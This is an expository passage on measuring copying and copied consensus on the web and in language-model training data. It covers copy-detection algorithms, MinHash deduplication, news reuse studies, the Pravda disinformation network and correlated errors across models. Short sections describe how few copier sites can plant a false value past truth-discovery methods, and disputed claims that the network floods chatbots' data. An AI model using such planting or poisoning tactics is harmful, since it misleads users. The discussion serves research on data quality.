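Two websites may share errors because one copied the other, both copied a third, or one copied a copy of the other. Dong, Berti-Equille and colleagues (2010), in *Global Detection of Complex Copying Relationships Between Sources*, point out that testing one pair at a time cannot tell these cases apart, so they use additional clues. If a bookstore writes some authors' names as "Loshin, Peter" and others as "Jonathan Lazar", and each style matches a different store, it probably copied from both. A website is also more likely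 to be the copier if the data it shares with another site are much more or less accurate than the rest of its data. In the bookstore data, this method found stores that seemed to copy from as many as 17 others, and chains of copying up to nine steps long.

These distinctions matter more for tracing who copied whom than for finding out what is true. In the 2009 simulations, adding indirect copying did not change the method's accuracy when there were at least 50 websites. If two websites copied a common source that is missing from the data, the program may report that they copied each other, but it will still discount their agreement.

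### Accurate sources and small overlaps

Copying from an accurate source leaves few shared errors to find. With the settings of the state capitals example, two websites that are 99 percent accurate would have to agree on about 170 true values, with no disagreements, before copying became as likely as independence. Failing to detect this copying does no harm while the original is right. But when the original makes a rare mistake, every copier repeats it, and the mistake looks credible because these sources are usually right.

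Someone planting a falsehood can exploit this. The 2009 simulations tested how many websites it took to plant a false value among 25 other websites. A thousand failed if they copied everything from a single site, because the program discounted them. Four were enough when that site was right about everything except the planted value and the others copied 80 percent of its data, filling in the rest at random. Apart from the planted value, such a copier's data look just like those of an independent website that is right 80 percent of the time. Planting five false values took more than 700 websites, because each additional shared error made the copying easier to detect.

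The method also needs the two sources to have many items in common. Of about 385,000 pairs of bookstores, only 2,916 had at least ten books in common. Two news articles about one fire may share only a handful of facts, and a program must first extract those facts from the prose. Metales and colleagues tried a simpler test on news, checking whether an article introduces new entities, such as names. The test recognized most rewrites by language models, which their comparison of wording had missed, but it caught only 17 percent of articles naturally derived from the same source.

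### Shared errors and opinions without copying

Two websites can also share a false value without copying. Some of the flight websites gave the time of takeoff as the departure time, while most gave the time the plane left the gate. Two websites that separately chose the less common definition would differ from the airline's times in the same way on flight after flight, and the score would rise each time. A program that reported copying would be wrong, but it could still be right to discount their agreement, because their errors have a common cause.

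Opinions have no true value, so the formula has no *P* for them, and a program can only check whether two people agree more often than chance would predict. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009), in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, warn that this test can mistake shared taste for copying. Two science fiction fans may give the same ratings to every Star Wars film, and two people with the same politics may answer a series of questions alike, without influencing each other. Counting the two fans as one person would then miscount how many people like the films. Dependence can also produce disagreement, as when a reviewer dislikes a rival's taste and always gives the opposite rating. Averaging their ratings would cancel out the rival's opinion.

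## How much of the text on the web is reposted?

Programs can compare facts across bookshop or flight-tracking websites because those sites list the same items. Most web pages don't contain such lists, so researchers who measure copying on the web usually look for near-duplicate wording instead, as developers do when they clean training data.

### How a program finds near-duplicates

Jaccard similarity compares the overlapping runs of words in two texts, which programmers call *shingles*. Take four sentences about the warehouse fire and shingles of three words:

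- A: "The fire started in the boiler room on Monday."
- B: "The fire started in the boiler room, police said."
- C: "Monday's blaze began in the boiler room."
- D: "The fire started in the loading bay on Monday."

A and B contain seven shingles each and share five. Together they contain nine different shingles, so their Jaccard similarity is 5/9, or 0.56. C makes the same claim as A in other words, but A and C share only two of their ten different shingles, a similarity of 0.20. D contradicts A, but they share three of their eleven different shingles, a similarity of 0.27.

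MinHash speeds up the comparison by replacing the shingles of each page with a short list of numbers. A hash function gives every shingle a number that looks random but is the same wherever the shingle occurs. The program notes the smallest number on each page, then repeats this with other hash functions. This table does it four times for A and B, using the numbers 1 to 9:

| Shingle | Found in | Hash 1 | Hash 2 | Hash 3 | Hash 4 |
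|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the fire started | both | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| fire started in | both | 7 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| started in the | both | 2 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| in the boiler | both | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| the boiler room | both | 5 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| boiler room on | A | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| room on Monday | A | 3 | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| boiler room police | B | 6 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| room police said | B | 1 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
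| **Smallest in A** | | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Smallest in B** | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The last two rows are the *signatures* of A and B. They agree in two of four places, which gives an estimated similarity of 0.5. The estimate works because each of the nine shingles is equally likely to receive the lowest number. The two minimums match exactly when the shingle that receives it appears in both sentences, so the probability of a match is 5/9, which is the Jaccard similarity. With 64 hash functions, the estimate is typically off by about 0.06.

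Comparing every pair of signatures would still take too long. The program therefore cuts each signature into *b* bands of *r* numbers and considers a pair only if at least one whole band matches. A pair with similarity *J* passes with probability

1 − (1 − *J*^*r*)^*b*.

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a collection of Polish texts from before 1918, used eight bands of eight numbers. With this setting, a pair with similarity 0.9 passes 99 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for a pair at 0.8 and 3 percent for a pair at 0.5. Finally, the program joins matching pairs into clusters, so if one page matches a second and the second matches a third, all three end up in the same cluster.

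Jaccard similarity compares whole documents, so it misses a short text inside a long one. A 300-word story reprinted on a 1,500-word page scores about 0.2. In the Polish collection, deduplication removed 418 of 298,102 documents. A later check for partial overlap found that in about 6 percent of 2,944 sampled documents, at least half the text also appeared elsewhere in the training data.

### Near-copies in the news

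Metales and colleagues used MinHash to measure copying between news outlets. They drew 200,000 English articles at random from CC-News, a public archive of news pages, covering 6,877 outlets from 2017 to 2019. They split the first 2,000 characters of each article into five-word shingles and linked two articles from different outlets if their estimated similarity was at least 0.6.

The program linked 37,705 articles, or 18.9 percent, to a near-copy at another outlet. These articles formed 12,243 clusters, averaging about three articles each. Only two outlets were involved in 7,550 of the clusters, while 165 clusters involved 11 to 50 outlets. Keeping one article per cluster would shrink the whole sample by 12.7 percent.

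To find out why the articles matched, the researchers labeled 150 of the linked pairs:

| Reason for the match | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both outlets ran the same news agency story | 52 |
| Both outlets belonged to one owner | 40 |
| Both outlets licensed the same column or broadcast report | 22 |
| Both outlets printed the same press release | 8 |
| One outlet republished the other's article | 1 |
| False match caused by shared page text | 27 |

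An AI assistant drafted these labels. Two of the researchers then labeled 100 pairs without seeing the drafts, and they agreed in every case on whether one text depended on the other or on a common source. Sharing within a media group and licensing together account for more pairs than news agencies do, so looking only for agency credits would miss about half of the real copies.

The 27 false matches do not explain the 18.9 percent share of linked articles. When the researchers deleted every line that occurred in 20 or more articles, the share of genuine matches among the labeled pairs rose from 82 to 97 percent, but the share of linked articles stayed the same. Comparing full texts instead of openings raised that share only to 19.4 percent.

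The true share must be higher, because the sample contained only about 28 percent of the archive and the measurement missed reworded copies. An article with one near-copy in the archive had a 28 percent chance that the copy was in the sample, while an article with five had an 81 percent chance that at least one was. The measurement therefore missed most of the small clusters.

### Copies in different words

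The program that Metales and colleagues used linked 92 percent of edited reprints to their originals, but none of the versions that language models had reworded. The reworded versions had a median similarity to the originals of only 0.04 to 0.06.

The researchers' entity-novelty test works because rewording usually keeps entities such as names, dates and amounts. It lists the entities and quotations in the later of two articles and calculates the share that the earlier one lacks. If an article about the fire mentions the owner, the street, the fire chief, Monday and an insurer, and only the insurer is new, its novelty is 1/5. The test flags the later article as a copy if its novelty is below 0.4.

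| Later article | Median novelty | Flagged as a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded by the language model phi4 | 0.21 | 91% |
| Reworded by phi4 with invented details added | 0.31 | 74% |
| Written by a journalist from the same source | 0.57 | 17% |
| Independent report of the same event | 0.68 | 1% |

The test works well on machine rewrites because the models had instructions to keep every fact. A journalist who rewrites an agency story or a press release usually adds some names and figures, which makes the result look much like independent reporting. The test also ignores what an article claims about its entities, so "the minister confirmed it" and "the minister denied it" would get the same score.

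The bottom two rows come from 250 pairs of articles, selected because they covered the same event with little shared wording. Two researchers labeled the pairs separately and agreed that 100 were independent and 63 had the same source. Of these 163 pairs whose relationship they could identify, nearly 39 percent depended on a common source, and the near-duplicate program would have linked none of them. This rate does not apply to news in general, because the researchers chose pairs with similar headlines and at least three entities in common, but it shows how much copying a wording threshold can miss.

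Even a small overlap in wording helped identify pairs with the same source. Using the amount of overlap to tell a same-source pair from an independent pair gave the right answer 90 percent of the time, compared with only 61 to 63 percent for the entity tests. Journalists often keep a few long passages from their source, and a fixed threshold of 0.6 ignores that evidence.

Copies of the same article in older newspapers can differ widely. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) reports that pairs of reproduced newspaper articles had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.30 with three-word shingles, and that 19 percent of the pairs shared no run of ten words. The eight bands of eight used for the Polish texts would detect only about one in 2,000 pairs with a similarity of 0.30. Scanning errors caused many of the differences, so copies between modern websites should be easier to find, although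 abridgement and translation still alter them.

Some developers look for similar meaning as well as similar wording. In *CuraWeb* (2026), this step raised the number of duplicates found in mathematics and physics pages from about 970,000 to 1.65 million, and in pages from practical reference websites from 2.33 to 3.93 million. Some of the additional pages may not be copies. When Metales and colleagues compared news articles by meaning, independent reports of an event scored nearly as similar to the original as rewrites did. A filter for meaning could therefore remove the three street reporters' articles along with the agency reprints, or keep only one of the three.

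### Repeated visits, boilerplate and reposting

Figures for whole training collections are much higher than 18.9 percent. The Olmo 3 developers, for example, cut their web pages from 38.7 billion to 9.7 billion, as described earlier. But these figures mix reposting with other kinds of repetition. If a crawler visits one page ten times, the collection contains ten copies of it, even though only one website published it.

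Repeated visits to the same pages can account for most of the duplication in a collection. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a set of 79 million English-language state media articles taken from FineWeb, an open training corpus whose developers removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls. Keeping only the latest version from each web address left 21 million articles, so almost three quarters of the entries came from repeat visits to the same pages. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) compared two crawls of the web in seven South Slavic countries or languages. The share of repeated addresses had a correlation of 0.91 with the share of repeated texts.

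A person could tell from the addresses that these entries are not separate reports, but a language model that learns only from the text cannot. Each repeated visit left in the corpus therefore adds as much weight to a claim as a reprint would. FineWeb's developers kept the repetition between crawls because models trained on the more thoroughly deduplicated version performed worse.

*Boilerplate*, the standard text that fills out web pages, can produce even larger counts. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues) reports one 61-word sentence that appears more than 60,000 times in C4, another web corpus. *K2-V2* describes what its developers found in the near-duplicate clusters of TxT360, a collection built from 99 crawls. Small clusters were typically versions of one page that its owner had updated over the years, such as a staff list. Clusters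 of 1,000 or more usually contained disclaimers, terms and conditions and other templates that companies use across many websites. These templates come from different publishers, but they rarely make claims about the world that a reader would want confirmed. Cluster size is therefore a poor guide to how many websites repeat a claim, although the developers did use it to decide how often to repeat pages in training.

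The amount of duplication found also depends on how thoroughly the developers search. Olmo 3 and TxT360 draw on nearly the same crawls, but removing exact copies eliminated 67 percent of Olmo 3's pages and 18 percent of TxT360's, which fell from 48.8 billion to 40.2 billion. Olmo 3's developers compared the whole collection at once. TxT360's developers did a "local" search first and left the rest to a later search for near-duplicates across the whole collection. Thorough searches take a lot of time and storage. *LSHBloom* (2024) estimates that a standard MinHash program would need 200 days and 277 terabytes for five billion documents.

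Differences between sources are easier to see in news collections, because developers can apply the same procedure to several of them. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) reports that a MinHash search removed 22.4 percent of 5.8 million Armenian documents, most of them from news outlets, but only 0.9 percent of a Russian collection gathered by the same crawler. A second program flagged 23.5 percent of the Armenian documents, so the high figure is not due to the choice of program. The developers attribute the high figure to the Armenian news industry. If they are right, a single reposting rate for the web would hide very large differences between countries and languages.

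### How much do newspapers take from agencies and press releases?

Researchers can find more copying when they have the original material to compare with. In *The Quality and Independence of British Journalism*, Lewis, Williams and colleagues studied 2,207 domestic news items from two weeks in spring 2006. They chose the Guardian, the Independent, the Times, the Daily Telegraph and the Daily Mail because they expected these newspapers to rely least on ready-made material. For each item, they searched for agency stories, press releases and earlier coverage on the same subject.

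| Use of agency copy or other media | Share of items |
|---|---|
| Took everything from it | 30% |
| Took most of the content from it | 19% |
| Mixed it with other information | 13% |
| Relied mainly on other information | 8% |
| Had agency coverage available but didn't use it | 5% |
| No sign of agency coverage | 25% |

Nearly half of the items came wholly or mainly from news agencies or other media, but only 1 percent credited an agency as the author. The Telegraph ran a front-page story about broken sewer pipes at Wembley stadium under its own reporter's name. Most of the story's main facts and quotations had appeared in Press Association copy the day before, and the rest matched stories in the Sun and the Evening Standard. A reader who saw all these stories might have thought that several newspapers had investigated the pipes.

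Press releases were the main or only source of 19 percent of the items. Agencies also write stories from press releases, so a newspaper can receive the same claim directly from a company and again from an agency, and the second version may look like confirmation. Agency copy, other media and press releases together were the main or only source of 60 percent of the items.

A reporter who starts from agency copy can still add evidence by checking it. About half of the newspaper items showed some attempt to verify the main source or put it in context, but Lewis and colleagues judged the attempt meaningful in fewer than one in five. This count misses any checks that left no trace in the article. The researchers also couldn't rule out that some reporters had consulted the agency's sources themselves, although they thought this unlikely to explain the close matches.

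A Dutch study, *Subsidizing the news?*, found less copying of press releases than the British study did. It used a program to trace 4,455 releases from companies and campaigning organizations through ten years of newspaper and agency coverage. About one newspaper article in ten had started from a release, but neither the newspapers nor the agency routinely copied the text. The findings differ partly because the British study counted rewritten releases as copied content, whereas the Dutch study counted only verbatim copying. Dutch newspapers may also have depended less on releases.

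The same difference in method helps explain why the British researchers found that nearly half of newspaper items depended on other media, while the CC-News measurement linked only 18.9 percent of articles. The British researchers had access to the agency copy and read each item for borrowed facts. The CC-News program could link an article only if the sample contained another with nearly the same words. Still, the British figure covers five newspapers in 2006, when reporters were producing about three times as much copy as twenty years before, so it is not an estimate for today's web.

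### Websites that republish in bulk

Some networks of websites exist mainly to repeat other people's claims. In February 2024 VIGINUM, a French government agency that monitors foreign interference, exposed one known as Portal Kombat or Pravda. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the network has more than 190 websites in many languages and published over 3.6 million pro-Russian articles in 2024. That is about 50 articles per website per day. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network takes all its content from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and similar sources.

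Near-duplicate detection would find only part of this copying, since a translated article shares hardly any word sequences with the original. The TildeOpen developers instead kept the whole network out of their model's training data by blocking its web addresses. Blocking addresses works in any language, but only after someone has identified the network.

Several organizations have suggested that the network is really aimed at language models. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute this, noting that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions, used obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with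 answers that repeated it.

In their own audit, the researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots from two locations, repeating each question four times, and got 416 answers. Only 21 answers, or 5 percent, supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers cited the network, nearly all of them from Microsoft's Copilot, and only four of the 34 used the citation to support a false claim. All 34 were responses to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had hardly covered. The researchers conclude that chatbots cite the network because of *data voids*, topics on which a search finds little reliable information, and that there is little evidence that the network has manipulated chatbots through sheer volume.

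The audit is good evidence that the one-in-three figure does not describe ordinary use, but weaker evidence about training. The chatbots could search the web, so a citation may show only what the search returned that day. The 416 answers also came from just 13 questions, put to models from the spring of 2025. Data voids and deliberate flooding can also occur together. If nobody else has written about an invented laboratory in Armenia, a single article may supply the answer, and the network's other copies may add little.

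State-controlled media can repeat claims on an even larger scale without hiding who they are. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, searched CulturaX, an open training corpus, for Chinese-language documents whose five-word sequences matched news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found 3.1 million, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese-language documents, about 41 times the rate of matches with Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24 percent. Copied text that makes up little of a whole corpus can therefore make up much of a model's training text on a particular subject.

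## Could these methods measure copied consensus in a web corpus?

Programs that compare wording find reprints but miss most rewritten copies, and programs that compare facts need many pages about the same items. Tracking repeated misprints or building family trees of texts might find some of the copies these programs miss, because a mistake can survive when the sentence around it changes. But no published study appears to have used either method to estimate how much of a training corpus consists of copies.

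Researchers have applied parts of the idea to language models and chain-letter petitions. *Stemma* (2026) adapts the editors' method by treating each language model as a manuscript, each question as a line of text, and the model's answers as variant readings, which may reveal which models derive from which. *Summarizing Diverging String Sequences, with Applications to Chain-Letter Petitions* (2020) deals with the family trees of petitions that spread as chain letters. It notes that news and rumors differ from petitions in that changing their content can make people more or less likely to pass them on.

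The closest thing to a trial on web text is a study of Facebook posts. *Information Evolution in Social Networks* (Adamic, Lento and colleagues, 2014) followed thousands of texts that users copied into their own status updates between 2009 and 2011, when Facebook had no "share" button for them. The researchers knew who was friends with whom, so they could link each new version to the most similar one that a friend had already posted. For one text about health care, 89 percent of copies were exact and the rest contained a change. Some users replaced "the rest of the day" with "the next 24 hours", and later copies kept the new phrase.

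For 121 of the 123 largest groups of texts, the popularity of versions followed a power law with an exponent close to 2. The misprint model predicts the same exponent if everyone copies and changes are rare. So the model can describe how altered texts spread online, but, as with citations, its exponent is a poor guide to *R*.

### A procedure

To apply both methods to a claim on the web, a researcher could take these steps:

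1. Choose a claim that comes with details people can get wrong, such as a date, a quotation or a name, and find the correct details in the original source.
2. Collect every page that states the claim from a raw crawl, before deduplication. Keep one page per web address unless its text has changed. Search for names and numbers as well as phrases, to catch rewritten copies.
3. List the wrong details. Set aside any that two people could easily get wrong in the same way, and any that come from a page template or a shared database.
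4. Group the pages by shared error. If there are enough errors, draw a stemma for each group.
5. Count the pages with an error (*T*) and the distinct errors (*D*), and calculate *R*, the share of pages whose authors took the details from the original.
6. Repeat the steps for claims whose provenance is known, and compare the results.

The third step requires judgment. *Multi-Level Modeling of Quotation Families Morphogenesis* (2012) distinguishes small changes to quotations from large ones, which bloggers and journalists probably make on purpose to draw attention to one part. Two journalists may separately cut a speech down to its most striking sentence, so a shared cut is weaker evidence of copying than a shared wrong word. Details from the middle of a text are more useful than those from its beginning or end. Adamic and colleagues found that a run of four words in the middle of a text's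 most popular version survived in 70 percent of the other versions, compared with 59 percent for the first four words and 50 percent for the last four.

Near-duplicate clusters cannot replace the fourth step. Metales and colleagues point out that two articles summarizing the same press release, and a third that copies one of them, would all end up in one cluster. A stemma would show that the third article derives from another article, while the first two derive from the press release.

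For the last step, researchers could use the METER corpus, which Metales and colleagues describe as a collection for measuring how British newspapers reuse Press Association stories. They could also test the methods on synthetic text. The training data described in *K2-V2* include about 950 billion words of questions and answers that one small language model generated from web documents. If developers record which document each answer came from, they know the source of every copy.

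### An invented example

In an invented example, an engineer named Ruth Hallam inspects 1,214 bridges in 1987 and publishes a survey that finds 37 percent of them unsafe. Years later, 5,000 web pages repeat her finding, along with the year and the number of bridges. On 150 of these pages, one of the details is wrong. Of the 30 distinct errors, 20 appear on one page each, five on four pages each and four on ten pages each. The most common error, "1,241 bridges", appears on 70 pages.

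The formula from the study of citations gives

*R* = (30/150) × (4,850/4,970) ≈ 0.195.

This estimate is fragile. Recent errors have had little time to spread, and correcting for this lowers *R* to 0.13. Leaving out "1,241 bridges" raises the uncorrected estimate to 0.36, because nearly half of the pages with an error contain that error. The calculation also assumes that the 97 percent of pages without an error arose in the same way as the 3 percent with one.

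If 0.195 is taken at face value, about 975 pages got their numbers directly from Hallam's survey. Like the citations by people who consulted the Kosterlitz and Thouless paper, these pages are independent evidence only of what the source says. Consensus inflation is therefore about 5 for the claim that her survey gave a figure of 37 percent. For the claim that 37 percent of the bridges were unsafe, there may be only one source, and consensus inflation would then be 5,000.

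No one could tell from the error counts whether a second engineer had inspected the bridges and confirmed the result. To count the sources for the claim, someone would have to read the pages and find out which authors had evidence of their own.

### How web text would distort the estimate

Someone who pastes a paragraph is unlikely to mistype a number in it, but this hardly affects the formula. Simkin and Roychowdhury show that if copyists never add errors, *R* is exactly *D*/*T* on average, which is 0.20 in the example. But pasting leaves fewer errors to count. If everyone pasted from one correct page, there would be no errors, and *R* could have any value. People edit what they paste, as the Facebook texts show, but many of their changes are additions at the beginning or end, which don't alter the details of a claim.

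Correcting errors makes copying look rarer than it is. When a spelling checker or an editor fixes a repeated error, *T* falls, but *D* stays the same if another page still contains it. If corrections removed half of the errors in the example at random, *T* would fall to 75 but *D* only to about 20, raising *R* to 0.26. Automatic correction can be thorough. *Cleaning Dirty Books* (2021) describes a program for scanned books that fixes more than six times as many errors as it introduces.

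Journals often fail to remove references to works that may not exist. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed 2,241 biology preprints that cited works the researchers could not find in any database. About 85 percent of the suspect references attributed to language models were still there when journals published the papers.

A language model that rewrites a page can remove old errors and invent new details. If it added 100 pages to the example, each with a different invented number, *T* would rise to 250 and *D* to 130. The formula would then give 0.51, although the new pages contain no new evidence.

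Readers also choose what to copy. On Facebook, versions with more spelling mistakes were slightly less popular, and versions that accidentally included the text of Facebook's buttons were about a quarter as popular as the rest. If pages with errors are copied less often than correct ones, *T* is too small and *R* too large. The reverse can happen if the wrong detail makes a better story.

Errors that different people can easily make independently have the opposite effect to correction. Several Facebook texts asked users to add their birthplace or star sign, so people who had not copied each other often produced identical versions. In the bridge example, swapping two digits of 1,214 is an easy mistake. If 35 of the 70 pages with "1,241 bridges" got it from separate slips, there were 64 new errors rather than 30, and *R* should be 0.42. Repeated crawls of one page have a similar effect. If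 the 70 pages were all one page saved 70 times, *R* should be 0.37.

Some pages combine several sources, which manuscript editors call contamination. *Testing stemmata against the evidence* (2026) still lists this among the unsolved problems of computer-drawn family trees. On Facebook, someone combined a text against bullying with one about a sick child, and users made more than 10,000 exact copies of the result. A page with errors from two sources belongs to two groups. But an author who compares two sources may notice that they disagree and look up the right number, which removes an error and raises *R*.

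Deduplication distorts the measurement most. Changing one number in a 300-word article leaves the two versions with a Jaccard similarity of about 0.97 when compared by five-word runs, so a program would normally treat the correct and incorrect versions as duplicates and keep one. If it left a single page for each error, *T* would equal *D* and *R* would be 1, as if nobody had copied.

| Problem in the bridge example | Estimate with the problem | Estimate without it | Effect on *R* |
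|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections remove half of the errors | 0.26 | 0.195 | Too high |
| A model adds 100 pages with different invented details | 0.51 | 0.195 | Too high |
| Deduplication leaves one page per error | 1.00 | 0.195 | Too high |
| Half of the pages with "1,241" got it from separate slips | 0.195 | 0.42 | Too low |
| The pages with "1,241" are repeat visits to one page | 0.195 | 0.37 | Too low |

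These problems may partly cancel out, but nobody knows their relative size on the web, so neither the formula's result nor a simple adjustment to it would be reliable. Deduplication is the easiest problem to avoid, because a researcher could group the pages in the raw crawl and then check which members of each group remain in the training corpus. That would show how many copies the model saw, including rewritten ones that deduplication missed.

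### A nonsense phrase with more than one possible origin

By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing "vegetative electron microscopy," a phrase that doesn't refer to any real scientific technique. A pseudonymous Russian chemist pointed it out in November 2022 on PubPeer, a website where scientists comment on published papers. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, he found it in a paper that the publisher Springer Nature later retracted. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent research, searched for it and found it in several more papers, most with authors from Iran.

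Magazinov suggested the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" came from a scan of a 1959 article printed in two columns. The word "vegetative" is in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, so a program that ignored the gap between the columns would join them. He thought a language model might have learned the phrase from this scan and written it into a text that other papers then plagiarized.

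Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, describe another possible origin of the nonsense phrase. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a common technique. Two Iranian papers used the phrase in English captions and abstracts in 2017 and 2019, probably because of a translation error.

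Readers of Language Hat's blog post *Vegetative Electron Microscopy* found further evidence of mistranslation. One noticed that many of the papers print the phrase next to "SEM", the usual abbreviation for scanning electron microscopy, and that one paper uses the phrase when summarizing earlier research that had used a scanning electron microscope. A published correction to another paper also replaced "vegetative" with "scanning". The publisher Elsevier at first defended the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper in question was about cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction.

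Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had learned the phrase by giving them passages from the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", but the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error also appeared in later models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers compared what is known about the models' training data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely source. They did not find the page from which GPT-3 learned the phrase, and Common Crawl is too large for most researchers outside big companies to search. The test also doesn't show that anyone used a language model to write the 22 papers.

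Mistranslation is the best explanation for the papers that print "SEM" beside the phrase. Language models may have learned the phrase from the 1959 scan, or its appearance there may be a coincidence. The misprint formula would count one distinct error in 22 papers and treat 21 of them as copies. But if several translators, or one translation program, confused the two Farsi words on separate occasions, those papers are not copies of each other.

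A search for the phrase would also find news stories and blog posts about the mistake. Snoswell and colleagues note that deleting every page with the phrase would remove their own article. Counting errors therefore requires separating pages that make a mistake from pages that discuss it, which is hard to automate for thousands of claims.

### A nickname that returned to Wikipedia with a citation

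Eric Randall described a better-documented case in The New Yorker in 2014. In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old student from New York, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a South American relative of the raccoon. He added, without a source, that the animal was also known as a "Brazilian aardvark". Breves had made this up after he and his brother saw coatis in Brazil and mistook them for aardvarks, which live only in Africa.

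About a year later, Breves searched for the name and found it on hundreds of websites. It later appeared in the Independent, the Daily Mail and a book from a university press. By 2014, Wikipedia's article cited a 2010 Telegraph article for the nickname. A reader who checked the citation would have found a national newspaper apparently confirming a name that had started on Wikipedia.

This case avoids the main difficulty with the microscopy phrase. Two people are very unlikely to invent "Brazilian aardvark" separately, and Wikipedia stores every dated version of its articles. Randall found no earlier use of the name online. Every page that gives the nickname repeats the invention, so *T* equals *N* and the formula gives an *R* of zero. This is correct because there was no genuine source. Wikipedia hoaxes with a confirmed author would therefore be good tests of the procedure.

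They would also show why a stemma needs dated versions of each page. The 2008 version of the coati article is an ancestor of the newspaper stories, while the later version cites one of them. A deduplication program that keeps the most recent copy would discard the 2008 version. The surviving pages would then make it look as if Wikipedia took the name from the Telegraph.

The claim about the nickname also became partly true once newspapers and readers started calling coatis Brazilian aardvarks. Their usage is evidence of what people call the animal now, but not of whether anyone used the name before July 2008.

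### Pages that share a language model

If two website owners ask the same chatbot a question and publish its answer, their pages may contain the same error even though neither owner copied the other. The pages are still not independent, because both depend on what one model learned. Different chatbots can also make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched 33 percent of the time. In a second comparison, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random picks.

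Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed on wrong answers more often. But accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. An editor who found that many shared errors in two manuscripts would conclude that they were closely related.

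Random guessing is a low baseline, however. Some wrong answers are tempting, and people who have never met also choose them more often than chance predicts. The excess over 33 percent therefore doesn't measure how much the models learned from the same text.

Newer studies also find many shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right. If 15 websites each published a different model's answers, a reader who trusted the majority would be right less often than one who read only the best model's site.

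*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured errors in rough numerical estimates. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 answers from different models were equivalent to 1.65 independent answers. The errors in 30 answers from one model had a correlation of 0.91, which makes them equivalent to 1.1 independent answers under Clemen and Winkler's formula. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than models from different families. The study does not identify the cause of the shared errors.

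In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast the answers to 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes three forecasts worth about 1.2 independent ones. Among human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3, but the comparison is loose because the human figures come from other research. Forecasters also err together whenever something unlikely happens, even if they forecast separately.

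Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four models and found that a set of 11 words turned up in 88.3 percent of them. The words included the names Elias, Mara and Elara, as well as lighthouses and clockmakers. They are uncommon in published fiction and in the text used for the first stage of training. Their probable source is preference data, the examples of better and worse answers that developers use in later training. The words do occur there, and all the current models have probably learned from the same examples. A program that looked for shared oddities would put these stories in one copy family, although none of the models had copied another's story.

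When pages agree because they share a model, a program could be right to discount their agreement but wrong to report copying, as with the flight websites that shared a definition of departure time. A copied error spreads only to people who have seen an earlier page, whereas a model's error can appear on new pages whenever someone asks the model the same question.

Invented references show how hard it can be to tell copied agreement from independent agreement. Zhao and colleagues estimate that four large collections of papers gained almost 147,000 references to nonexistent works in 2025. They counted only the increase in untraceable references since language models came into wide use, so that ordinary mistakes would not inflate the figure. But their check accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it. This rule avoids counting genuine works as invented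 when the databases lack them, but it would also accept an invented work once several authors had copied the reference or received it from the same model.

Dates and citations could help separate the two routes. If a paper shares an invented reference with another paper it cites, the author may well have copied the reference from there. If neither paper cites the other, a researcher could ask the chatbots available at the time for references on the topic and check whether any chatbot produces the same title. An error on a page published before a model existed cannot have come from that model, but the model may have learned the error from the page.

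## What does repetition in training data do to what a model believes?

A language model learns a claim by predicting the words on the pages that repeat it, regardless of how the claim spread. In the warehouse example, with 31 articles for the boiler room and 3 for the loading bay, an idealised model gave the boiler room a probability of 31/34. The general rule takes a few lines to derive, and real models may depart from it where its assumptions don't hold.

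### Why training counts every copy

Suppose that the same prompt occurs many times in the training text, followed by answer A in *n*_A passages and by answer B in *n*_B. If the model gives A the probability *p* and B the rest, its total penalty is

*L*(*p*) = −*n*_A log *p* − *n*_B log(1 − *p*).

The slope of this curve is −*n*_A/*p* + *n*_B/(1 − *p*), which is zero when

*p* = *n*_A/(*n*_A + *n*_B).

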